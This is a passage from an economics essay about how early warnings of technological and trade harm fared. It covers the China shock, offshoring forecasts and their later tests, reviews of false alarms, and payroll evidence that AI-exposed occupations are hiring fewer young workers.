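The exposure map could have come earlier still, because it needs only import growth and a list of who works where. Scott had made a rough one for states by May 2000. Such a map would have shown which places were exposed to Chinese imports, but it could not by itself have predicted whether they would lose jobs overall. German factory towns also faced a surge of Chinese goods, but Germany sold China enough machinery and cars that the job gains roughly offset the losses. In 2000 nobody could rule out the same outcome in the United States, and the Clinton administration was telling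 Congress that it would happen.

The main obstacle was that few economists thought the question worth asking. Borjas and Ramey had studied trade and regional labor markets in 1995, so comparing places was not a new idea. But an economist who believed that workers moved freely would have expected to find no difference between towns and had little reason to spend a year checking.

### What economists now say they missed

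Krugman defends part of the old consensus. He thinks the estimates of the mid-1990s were probably correct for the trade of that time, and that nobody could have known how much trade would grow. Developing countries' manufactured exports have since tripled as a share of the world economy. He also says that he and his colleagues left out trade deficits because deficits matter little in the long run. The American deficit then widened sharply, and Krugman estimates that it explains more than half of the fall in factory employment between 1997 and 2005. That is a larger share than the China studies suggest, partly because he counts deficits with all countries.

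He accepts that economists made "a major mistake" by comparing broad classes of people, such as workers with and without college degrees, and paying little attention to particular industries and communities. He excuses their failure to predict the size of the shock because it was hard to foresee, but they could have studied which towns were vulnerable without knowing how fast China would grow.

In *Righting Globalization's Wrongs*, Hanson (2026) identifies three things that economists misunderstood. First, they overlooked how heavily some towns depended on a few industries that China was about to enter. Second, factories paid better than other local employers, and economists underestimated how much laid-off workers lose and how far those losses spread to house prices, shops and local taxes. Third, they expected people to leave depressed regions, but migration can take decades to even out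 regional differences, especially among older and less-educated workers. Economists could have understood all three, which concern how people and towns adjust, without forecasting Chinese growth. By 2000, labor economists had published good evidence on the second and third.

Neither Krugman nor Hanson thinks that blocking imports would now repair the damage. Krugman argued in 2019 that companies had made millions of decisions based on open trade, so reversing it would cause new disruption and hurt new people. Hanson reports that recent American tariffs have done little to restore factory jobs or earnings in the regions that the China shock hurt, and he favors subsidies for training and investment in distressed places. He cites Pittsburgh, which rebuilt its economy around health care and robotics after its steel industry declined. That took more than a generation, so many of the steelworkers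 who lost their jobs would have reached retirement age first.

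## Office work moved abroad: an alarm that outran the outcome

In the early 2000s hardly anyone was measuring what Chinese imports did to factory towns, but there was a loud public argument about office work moving abroad. Cheap telecommunications let American companies send bookkeeping or programming to India, and many people expected service jobs to follow factory jobs overseas. Economists call sending work abroad offshoring, whether it goes to a foreign branch of the same company or to another firm. In February 2004 Gregory Mankiw, President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser, said offshoring was probably good for the economy in the long run, and politicians in both parties attacked him.

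### Two famous numbers

Late in 2002 the market research firm Forrester predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015. Members of Congress and labor activists called the figure a cause for great alarm, according to HeraldNet's *Flight of jobs abroad on rise* (2004). In May 2004 Forrester raised the forecast slightly, to 3.4 million, and its estimate for the end of 2005 from 588,000 to 830,000. Its analysts had surveyed companies, visited India four times and rated each type of job by features such as how automated the work was and whether people abroad had the skills. They then assumed a growth curve for each group. By their count, 315,000 jobs had moved by the end of 2003, less than 1 percent of the jobs in the affected categories.

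The other number came from Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. In *Offshoring*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Blinder (2006) compared the coming change to an industrial revolution. He thought a job's safety depended less on skill than on whether a worker could deliver the service electronically with little loss of quality. By that test, taxi drivers and surgeons were safe, while call-center operators and many scientists were not. He estimated that 42 to 56 million American jobs, or 30 to 40 percent of the total, could move abroad, including 14 million in factories.

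Blinder's number was more than ten times Forrester's because he estimated how many jobs could move abroad, while Forrester forecast how many would. Readers soon confused the two. ITIF, a technology think tank, took Blinder to mean that one in three American jobs would probably go overseas in its 2006 rebuttal, *Apocalypse Soon?*

### How Blinder scored occupations

The first estimate was crude because it sorted whole industries. For the second, in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) and a research assistant sorted 817 occupations into four categories, using a government-sponsored database that describes the tasks in each. They classified each occupation by asking up to three questions. Must the worker be at a particular place in the United States? If not, must the worker be near the rest of the work unit? If so, must the whole unit be in the United States?

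| Category | Examples | Score | Workers in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | Data entry, programming, actuarial work | 76–100 | 8.2 million |
| Offshorable | Most factory jobs, accounting, credit analysis | 51–75 | 20.7 million |
| Hard to offshore | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 26–50 | 8.8 million |
| Nearly impossible | Child care, dentistry, taxi driving | 0–25 | 92.6 million |

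Within the first three categories, the two of them scored each job by judging how much personal contact it needed. Financial analysts, who mostly work with data, got 76, while sales managers, who have to persuade customers and motivate staff, got 26. The share of jobs that were offshorable was 22 percent counting only the top two categories and 29 percent counting the third as well. Blinder's best guess was 26 to 29 percent.

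Blinder acknowledged that the scores were opinions, and he tested them in two ways. A mechanical formula based on the same database produced a ranking that barely resembled his, with a correlation of 0.16. But it also rated telemarketers among the hardest jobs to move, which suggests the formula was at fault. He then hired a human resources professional to score the occupations independently. The two agreed on whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 occupations, or 73 percent. Random guesses with the same overall shares of yeses would have agreed on about 52 percent. The broad total is therefore more trustworthy than the score of any one occupation.

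Blinder cautioned that his scores were rankings rather than probabilities. Data entry scored 100 and medical transcription 95, which meant only that data entry was easier to move abroad. He would have preferred to estimate probabilities, but there was too little data on jobs that had already moved. He did not estimate how many jobs would move, but he expected far fewer than the number that could.

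In another paper, Blinder (2007) expected offshoring to force major changes in American industry, almost certainly in job security and probably in wages. He also noticed that his offshorability scores had almost no correlation with the government's job projections for 2004 to 2014, and made the testable suggestion that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than officials expected.

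### What happened to the exposed jobs

A decade later, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to census figures for 414 occupations and found no relationship between an occupation's score and its job growth. The result held whether or not he gave large occupations more weight, and when he left out the jobs Blinder had considered immovable. The official projections had correctly shown no such relationship.

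The most exposed occupations did shrink a little. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), Ozimek had data for 26 of the occupations Blinder called highly offshorable. Over ten years, fifteen added jobs and eleven lost them, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000. Data entry declined, while actuaries, whose work is just as easy to send by email, grew in number.

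Ozimek worked for Upwork, a website that sells the services of remote freelancers and so had an interest in good news about remote work. But the scores and the census data were public, and other evidence supports his conclusion. In a 2008 paper, Runjuan Liu and Daniel Trefler studied actual US trade in services with China and India and found only small effects on American workers. Blinder and Krueger's *Alternative measures of offshorability* (2013), which used a household survey, again estimated that about a quarter of jobs could move abroad, but found that holding such a job had no systematic effect on pay or on the chance of a layoff. Blinder had earlier found that the most exposed workers earned about 14 percent less than others with similar education, a possible early sign of foreign competition, but the later survey did not confirm this.

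These tests measure harm to American workers, not how much work moved abroad, and a good deal did move. By 2015 India's technology and outsourcing industry employed about 3.5 million people and earned more than half of its export income from American clients. The industry in the Philippines employed over a million, many of them in call centers. As a rough guess, two million people in the two countries may have been working for American customers. That is not far below Forrester's forecast, which may have been roughly right about how many people abroad would do such work. The mistake was to assume that each of them replaced an American. Some companies would never have offered telephone help at three in the morning at American wages.

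Job losses were large in a few occupations. The United States had about 390,000 computer programmers in 2004 and about 230,000 in 2018. Telemarketing jobs fell by more than half, although automatic dialing and a national do-not-call list explain part of the decline.

### Why most exposed jobs stayed

Hiring abroad at a lower wage saves a company money only if the extra coordination costs less than the difference in wages. Suppose an accountant costs $40 an hour in Ohio and an equally good one costs $15 in India. Moving the work saves $25 an hour in wages, but if an $80-an-hour manager has to spend an extra 15 minutes explaining and checking each hour of work, the saving drops to $5. At 20 minutes it disappears. Data entry needs little explanation, but much accounting depends on knowing the client. Blinder's questions were useful for judging whether a job could move, but they didn't measure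 whether moving it would save money. John McCarthy, the Forrester analyst behind the forecasts, recognized the problem, telling Rediff in 2004 that the complexity of going offshore would hold companies back.

Many companies used the same technology to let Americans work from home. Ozimek found that the share of people working at home had risen most in the occupations with the highest scores. This fits the coordination argument, since a colleague in another state shares the company's language, legal system and most of its working hours. Blinder had identified jobs that people could do remotely, but he expected the work to move farther away than it did.

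Growing demand also hid the work that left. If a quarter of an occupation's work moves abroad while demand for it grows by a third, the number of jobs at home is

0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1.00

times what it was, so the total doesn't change. Something like this happened in software. While programmers' jobs were disappearing, the number of software developers rose from about 780,000 to about 1.3 million. Part of that was a change of job title, and part was a change in the job itself. In Datamation's *Nearly 1 million IT jobs moving offshore*, McCarthy had predicted that programmers would do well if they learned to manage offshore projects and understand the business they worked for.

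Trade in services also runs in both directions. Anti-Dismal's *How many jobs are onshorable* (2009), a blog repost of an economist's reply to Blinder, predicted that many service jobs would move into rich countries as others moved out. Throughout this period, the United States exported more services than it imported.

The alarm itself may have caused some harm. The number of American students starting computer science degrees at major research universities fell by about half between 2000 and 2006. The collapse of the dot-com boom was probably the main reason, but headlines about programming jobs moving to India likely contributed. Students who avoided the subject because of those headlines missed one of the best job markets of the following decade.

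### Asking employers about work moved abroad

The government collected some evidence during the debate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had run a survey of mass layoffs since 1995, and in January 2004 it added questions about work that moved. *Mass layoff data indicate outsourcing and offshoring work* (Brown and Siegel, 2005) describes the method. State analysts looked for workplaces with at least 50 employees where at least 50 people had filed new claims for unemployment benefits within five weeks. They then telephoned the employer. If the layoff had lasted more than 30 days, they asked whether the company had moved the work to another of its own sites or to a different company, where the work had gone, and how many workers had lost their jobs as a result. Participation was voluntary, but 95 percent of employers took part in 2004.

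That year employers attributed 16,197 lost jobs to work that had left the country, about 2.5 percent of the jobs lost in large nonseasonal layoffs. More than 70 percent of the moves were to other places within the United States. Just over half of the moves abroad were to Mexico or China. Politicians were arguing about programmers, but about two-thirds of the surveyed layoffs involving moved work, domestic or foreign, were in manufacturing.

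The annual count of these job losses never rose above its first-year level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 12,030 in 2005, and the number stayed above 10,000 a year through 2009, even in a deep recession. It then fell to 5,336 in 2010 and 2,689 in 2012 (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2013, final tables). The total from 2004 to early 2013 was 87,280.

The survey ended that year because of budget cuts, not because of its findings. Automatic federal spending cuts took effect in March 2013, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had to save more than $30 million by the end of September. *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2013) explains that the Bureau eliminated the survey to protect its core programs. The only regular official count of jobs lost to offshoring therefore stopped two years before the date in Forrester's forecast.

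### Could better data have settled the argument?

By early 2006, the survey allowed a partial test of Forrester's figures, which implied that 515,000 service jobs would move abroad in 2004 and 2005. Employers in the survey reported 28,227 job losses from work moved abroad in those two years, across all industries. For both figures to be right, the survey would have had to miss about 95 percent of the moves.

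The survey could have missed many of the jobs that moved abroad. It left out workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, which accounted for 44 percent of jobs. It would also have missed a bank that moved the work of 30 clerks, or one that let its clerks retire and hired their successors in Manila. Levine (2010), in *Unemployment Through Layoffs and Offshore Outsourcing*, a report for Congress, warned that the survey probably understated losses among white-collar service workers in particular. The alarm was about those workers, so anyone who believed it had a fair reason to dismiss the low numbers. The survey also didn't count young people who were never hired, who accounted for much of the decline in factory work during the China shock.

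A better series would have come from a yearly survey of a sample of all employers, whether or not they had laid anyone off. It would have included how many people did each kind of work for them at home and abroad. Blinder (2007) wanted something similar. His slides for a talk at the Chicago Fed that year, *How many U.S. jobs might be offshorable?*, listed current data on offshoring among the things the country needed.

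With such a series, researchers could have checked Forrester's figure for the end of 2005 within a year or so, long before 2015. The argument about later years would have continued, because McCarthy expected the pace to pick up after 2005 and Blinder thought service offshoring was still in its early stages. But they could then have predicted how fast the count would rise, and each new year of data would have made their view more or less believable.

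Blinder's alarm was false for the decade after 2007, but it may not stay false. He was looking a decade or two ahead, so the period he had in mind isn't quite over. Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues point out that the growth of remote work during the pandemic could make jobs easier to offshore. A company that has learned to manage people it never meets has already overcome some of the obstacles to moving work abroad.

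### From exposure to loss

Blinder's scores are an exposure measure. They show how far a change could reach, and turning them into a forecast takes one more number:

jobs lost = jobs exposed × conversion rate.

The conversion rate is the share of exposed jobs that disappear within a stated period. With Blinder's middle estimate of 33.4 million exposed jobs, a rate of 1 percent means 334,000 lost jobs, and 50 percent means 16.7 million. Forrester's figure of 3.4 million was about a tenth of the 28 to 42 million service jobs that Blinder first thought could move, so the two figures were compatible. People disagreed about the conversion rate, mostly without saying so.

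Researchers can sometimes observe the rate at which exposed jobs are lost, as Autor and colleagues did when they compared towns' exposure to Chinese imports with the factory jobs those towns then lost. When the change is too new for that, a forecaster has to assume a rate, and should publish it with the period it covers so that others can check it against the first years of data. The same applies to the scores that now rank jobs by their exposure to AI. Without such a rate, a finding that a quarter of jobs are exposed is consistent with almost none of them disappearing, or nearly all.

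## What the four cases have in common, and how often warnings are wrong

People who judge warnings tend to leave out the share that come true, much as forecasters in the offshoring debate mostly left out the share of exposed jobs that would disappear. Four cases are too few to estimate how often warnings come true, but they show how long each step between a warning and a response can take.

| | Newspapers | Teenagers | Factory towns | Office work |
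|---|---|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | 1990, Ingle's memo | 2011, pediatricians' report | 2000, Scott's forecast | 2002, Forrester's forecast |
| First quantity to move | Classified revenue, from 2000 | Girls' reported sadness, 2013 | Factory jobs in exposed towns, by 2000 | None that lasted; the official count of moved jobs peaked in its first year, 2004 |
| First credible causal estimate | 2014 for advertising, 2021 for reporting | 2022, for college students | 2012 | 2008, finding little harm |
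| Harm widely accepted | 2009 | Not among researchers | About 2016 | Never |
| Response | Papers' own online services, 1993 | Australia's age limit, 2025 | Tariffs on Chinese goods, 2018 | New questions in a layoff survey, 2004 |
| Years from warning to estimate | 24 (31 for reporting) | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Years from first movement to estimate | 14 (21 for reporting) | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Years from warning to acceptance | 19 | – | 16 | – |
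| Years from warning to response | 3 | 14 | 18 | 2 |

Several of these dates are judgments. Columbia Journalism Review argued that newspaper classifieds held up from the end of the dot-com boom through 2006. Dating the decline from 2006 would cut the gap before the 2014 estimate from fourteen years to eight. The date of acceptance rests on the mood of 2009, when Congress was holding hearings on the state of the media and *Time* ran a cover story on how to save newspapers (Common Dreams, 2009). Even then, the analyst John Morton pointed out that most papers still had healthy profit margins, the same measure that owners had found reassuring in the 1990s.

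The cases also differed in whether public acceptance or research came first. People accepted that newspapers were in trouble five years before any economist had isolated a cause, because bankruptcies are hard to miss. The damage to factory towns became widely accepted only after economists had measured it. Public belief that social media harms teenagers is ahead of the research. *The Case Against Social Media*, from After Babel, cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 44 percent of parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health.

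The two quickest responses protected hardly anyone. Knight Ridder's online service was meant to help the company, and the layoff survey only counted jobs. The measures that imposed restrictions took fourteen and eighteen years, and the tariffs came about eight years after Chinese imports leveled off.

### Four patterns and the cases that fit them worst

Newspapers lost revenue and staff before they closed, and factory employment fell largely because fewer young people entered it. This suggests watching revenue and hiring before counting institutions. In the offshoring case, the drop in new computer science students looked like this kind of early sign, but software employment then grew. The forecasts had probably discouraged some students, so an alarm can lower the figure that seems to confirm it. Newspaper job ads also gave a premature signal. According to the American Journalism Review,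 the number of these ads was down in the late 1990s at dailies in Dallas, Los Angeles and New York, yet national classified revenue was still high in 2000. The pattern doesn't help with the case of teenagers, because there is no institution to count.

Averages hid concentrated damage in the factory towns, and may hide it among teenagers. With offshoring, the averages were reassuring and roughly right. Anyone whose prediction has failed can say that the average is hiding something. The claim becomes serious when the person making it says beforehand where the damage will be. Blinder did so by scoring occupations, and Ozimek found little damage in those with the highest scores.

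Secrecy explains a good part of the delay in only one of the four cases. Meta abandoned its study of people who stopped using Facebook, which fits the idea that harms stay hidden because the people with the best data have the least reason to publish. There are plenty of precedents. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) lists tobacco and asbestos companies, which concealed research on their products for decades, and soda makers that paid for distracting accounts of sugar's effects. But in the case of the China shock, the government published the jobs and import figures, and almost nobody combined them. The newspapers' trade association also published the industry's bad news every year. Opening companies' records would therefore help only where somebody already wants to look.

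The last pattern, that early warnings lack a mechanism or a number, fits the pediatricians' 2011 warning but not those of Robert Kaiser, Scott or Forrester. Kaiser named the mechanism precisely in a 1992 memo, writing "Design the electronic classifieds now," in a passage reproduced in Adweek's *New Brookings Essay Examines 'The Bad News About the News'*. Scott forecast an exact number of job losses. Forrester gave a mechanism, a number and a date, yet its warning misled people most. Nearly all the warnings failed to state which early data would count against them. Forrester came closest, with a figure for the end of 2005, but no government survey counted the same thing.

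### Seeing, believing and acting

A warning can fail at three stages. People may not see the harm, may see signs of it but not believe them, or may believe them but do nothing. The management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman drew a similar distinction between recognition, prioritization and mobilization, which West summarizes in *Best In Brief*. Bazerman doubts that the stages separate cleanly. In Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), he asks whether he failed to notice a problem or noticed it and failed to act, and says the answer is "often somewhere in the middle".

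The case of the factory towns was mainly a failure to detect harm. Economists never produced the town-by-town figures because they believed they would find nothing.

The newspaper owners saw the threat, and several believed it. Their failure was partly a failure to act, but the townspeople who were about to lose their reporters took no part in any of these meetings. Ingle wrote in his memo of "preserving the franchise of the newspaper". The Canadian Journalism Foundation's *A Cautionary Tale for Old Media*, which quotes that passage, suggests that Knight Ridder might have fared better had all 28 of its dailies embraced his plan. That may be right, but Schibsted's case showed that saving the company does not necessarily save the reporting.

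The public has argued for more than a decade about whether social media harms teenagers. Inside Meta, the obstacle was acting on the harm, at least for body image, where the company's own slides described the problem in 2019. The same harm can therefore be at different stages for different groups, and a remedy for one group may do nothing for another. For example, more surveys would not have told Meta much that it didn't know.

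Offshoring doesn't belong at any of the three points, because all three assume a real threat. In this case, people mistook an exposure score for a forecast. Anyone who looks only at warnings that people ignored will leave this case out and mistakenly recommend heeding every warning.

### The cases nobody remembers

These four cases are well known because harm occurred or because many people feared it. Few people write histories of technologies that spread quietly and did no damage, or remember warnings that got no attention and came to nothing. So the four cases cannot show how often warnings are right, and they are also weak evidence about early signs of harm. To know whether falling revenue is a reliable sign that an institution is in danger, a researcher would have to count the institutions that recovered after their revenue fell, and there may be a great many of them.

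Harms that someone prevented early are missing as well. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for such cases to find out whether preparing for advanced AI decades ahead had any precedent. Its researchers examined 20 leads, including the year 2000 computer bug and Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant microbes. They found no clear case in which people had tackled a severe and complex problem decades in advance without wider scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback on whether their efforts were working. Six cases, including Fleming's, seemed worth a closer look. A researcher spent only about half an hour on each lead, so the survey is weak evidence. Even preparations that at first seemed to have no feedback turned out to have some. New Orleans, for instance, could learn from hurricanes that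 came before Katrina.

### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

Critics of precaution often argue that regulators who act on early warnings will regulate harmless things. In 2013 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published a check of that claim, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms or overregulation, most of them from a handful of skeptical books and reports. For each case, they looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at national ones, and read the journal literature themselves if neither existed. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk was not real.

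| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

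The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because of a blight that did much less damage than feared.

The swine flu case shows how reasonable a false alarm can look. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and three popular theories about flu cycles all pointed to an epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign appeared, but according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and the epidemic never came. Some people died as a result of the program. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision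 was wrong given what officials knew, and the worry was understandable. Rejecting the stockpile is harder to defend, because it would have kept the option of vaccinating while avoiding most of the harm. Officials privately rejected it because they thought distribution would take too long.

Four out of 88 is under 5 percent, a strikingly low share for a list that critics compiled to show overregulation. But the figure depends heavily on the definition, which counts only false alarms that led to regulation and so leaves out other mistaken warnings. The MMR scare led parents to refuse a safe vaccine and is as clear a false alarm as one could find, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. Excluding the 32 undecided cases leaves 56, of which the four are 7 percent. If all eleven unregulated alarms were also unfounded, the share would be 15 out of 56, or 27 percent. That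 is too high, because the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

Cox (2007) went further in *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to the original version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He liked the idea of the test but objected that the reviewers had called risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Sometimes they had treated a statistical association as a proven cause, and sometimes they had taken a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value. A reviewer who does this will find few false alarms even if there are many. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the main result.

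Their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings has another weakness. The editors of the agency's first volume of case studies deliberately chose only ignored warnings. They also asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none they considered suitable. Comparing four false alarms with a collection selected this way cannot show which mistake is more common.

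A different starting list gives a very different answer. The sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 health warnings that caused public controversy in the United States between 1948 and 1971 and judged them with decades of hindsight. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he found 18 valid and 13 (42 percent) mistaken. His list is the better guide to warnings that make the news, because an earlier researcher had picked the cases for their controversy before anyone knew how they would turn out. But it leaves out warnings that never became controversial.

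Mazur also looked for ways to tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Heavy promotion in the press made no difference. Giving more weight to warnings from research institutions seems a sensible rule of thumb, but it would have failed on China, where a think tank with union ties came closer to the actual outcome than the official forecasters did.

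### Radio, comics and television

People who doubt the harm of social media often point out, correctly, that adults said the same things about radio. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a 1941 paper by Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies. She compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Americans owned about 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940, so parents had seen radio reach nearly every home within a generation.

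Comic books came next. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them, but teenage aggression did not go away. A US task force later called violent television programs "one major contributory factor" in the country's violence, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

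Orben sees the same four steps each time. A new technology spreads among children and alarms their parents. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they start over with crude questions, such as whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Before they reach better questions, a newer technology appears, and money and attention move to it.

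In Orben's account, people stopped asking about these worries without evidence having settled any of them, so it doesn't support the common reading of this history as a list of false alarms. Nobody in 1941 ran a regular survey of teenagers' moods, so an effect as large as the one economists later found when Facebook reached American colleges would have gone unnoticed. The history does count against the most extreme predictions, since the children who grew up with radio crime dramas did not become a visibly ruined generation, but it doesn't show whether radio did modest damage to some of them.

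The comparison is also limited because these were all worries about what children do in their free time, and adults seem especially prone to such worries. They justify some extra suspicion of the next warning of this kind, but they give no reason to doubt a warning about newspapers' advertising or a furniture town's imports.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an early-warning indicator goes off for 80 percent of the technologies that will do serious harm and for 10 percent of the harmless ones. How far to trust its warnings also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all technologies that do serious harm. The table shows how the indicator would perform on 1,000 technologies under two invented base rates.

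| | One in ten does harm | One in fifty does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful technologies | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of these) | 80 | 16 |
| Harmless technologies | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of these) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

The indicator is equally good in both columns. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of real harms it catches and f the share of harmless cases in which it goes off, the chance that an alarm is correct is

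(b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

An alarm that is right 14 percent of the time is still worth acting on in the earlier example of the C/(C + L) rule, where the threshold was 10 percent. But an official who acts on such alarms should expect to be wrong about six times out of seven, and to be criticized for it.

A second indicator makes alarms much more reliable if it is independent of the first. If it has the same error rates and the official acts only when both go off, alarms are right 88 percent of the time in the first column and 57 percent in the second. But the pair catches only 64 percent of real harms, and independent indicators are hard to find. A newspaper's advertising and its staff both shrink in a recession, for example, so seeing both fall is not much more informative than seeing one fall.

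None of the reviews gives the base rate. Mazur's 58 percent is the share of famous warnings that were true, and it doesn't cover technologies that nobody warned about. Little is known about the error rates either. Researchers can estimate how many harms an indicator would have caught by studying past harms, but to estimate its false-alarm rate they need cases in which nothing happened, and hardly anyone studies those. For some indicators, this would take fairly little work. For example, a researcher could take every occupation in old census records whose intake of young workers fell by a fifth, and count how many were smaller twenty years later.

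### Faster evidence, or better evidence

Even a good indicator is of little use if its readings come after the technology has become hard to change. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that evidence about digital products normally comes this late. They begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old Londoner who died by suicide in 2017. An inquest concluded that online content had contributed to her death, while scientists were still debating whether and how such technologies do harm.

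A University of Cambridge summary describes a feedback loop. Companies spend too little on safety research, so the work falls to independent scientists who lack money and access to data. Good causal evidence then comes late or never, which leaves governments with a weak case for regulating and companies with little reason to pay for research. The products may also change every week, so a study can be out of date before it is finished.

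Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harms, as some countries have for car crashes or polluted water. They would also add information about digital technology to existing records, such as those on deaths. They propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", a level of proof low enough that researchers can begin testing remedies while still studying the harm. A panel of experts or affected people would set the level, and would lower it for a company that obstructed research or hid its own safety tests. Finally, an independent body could rank products by their potential for harm, as is already done for some chemicals, so that buyers would favor the safer ones.

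The sliding standard is the cleverest of these ideas because it removes the advantage a company gains from withholding data. It will also produce more false alarms, which are tolerable when the remedy being tested is small and easy to withdraw, such as a changed default setting, but much less so when it is a national ban.

Registries would have helped more in some of the four cases than in others. A girl who feels worse after an hour on Instagram can report it, though she may be wrong about the cause. Nobody would have filed a report about the council meeting that no journalist attended, or the factory job that a school-leaver was never offered. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, an article on Matias's proposal, acknowledges a similar problem, in which some people are charged more than others for the same service and have no way of finding out.

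Other researchers put less weight on speed. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, argue that the best way to prepare for coming studies on AI and children is to correct the recurring flaws in research on earlier technologies. Both speed and better methods matter, and Orben herself asked for both in 2020. A fast study that measures only how many hours teenagers spend on a screen will still repeat an old mistake. But the damage in factory towns was discovered late because the data went unused for most of a decade, not because the methods were slow.

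## Entry-level work and AI: whether fewer beginners are an early sign

Several teams of economists now track American employment month by month, with much of their attention on beginners. Employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can partly do, such as programming and customer service. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason, and nobody knows whether the decline will spread to older workers.

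### Why beginners might be affected first

Leaving a post empty is cheaper than dismissing someone and attracts less notice. Firms may therefore respond to a new technology by cutting hiring before they lay anyone off, as Fairlie and Wu (2026) note in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. AI may also be better suited to beginners' work than to senior employees' work. Junior tasks tend to be standardized and to draw on textbook knowledge, which language models have absorbed, while experienced staff rely more on what they have learned on the job. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) adds that experienced employees might supervise AI tools instead of teams of juniors.

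Suppose an occupation has 30,000 members who each stay for exactly 30 years, so 1,000 join and 1,000 retire every year. If employers then halve their hiring, total employment falls by 500 a year, about 1.7 percent of the original workforce. This decline is slow, like the one in the earlier example of an occupation that cut its intake. The table also shows what happens if employers return to normal hiring after five years.

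| | Before the cut | 5 years after | 15 years after, with normal hiring since year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 30,000 | 27,500 | 27,500 |
| In their first 5 years | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| With 10 to 15 years' experience | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

Ten years after hiring recovers, the occupation has half the usual number of mid-career workers, who normally run projects and teach beginners. Employers can soften the shortage by promoting people faster, and it may not matter if AI can do the senior work by then. If AI can't, beginners hired in year 15 will still need twelve years to gain twelve years' experience.

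Harm to the occupation is also different from harm to young people. A graduate who becomes a nurse because no one would hire her as a programmer may do very well, but programming still has one fewer beginner.

### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. For the August 2026 update, they followed a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026.

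They ranked occupations by an exposure score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score combines the scores of its tasks and, like Blinder's offshoring scores, is not a forecast of job losses.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10 percent. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore

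1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19,

or 19 percent, below where it would be if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. For those aged 35 to 49, employment in exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

The gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations comes from hiring. Young workers' departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so layoffs can't explain the gap. It is largest where people use AI to do a task outright, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured with Anthropic's records of how people use its AI model, Claude. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automated use had about 10 percent less employment growth at ages 22 to 25, with almost no difference above age 50. Greater use of AI to assist workers was not associated with slower employment growth among the young.

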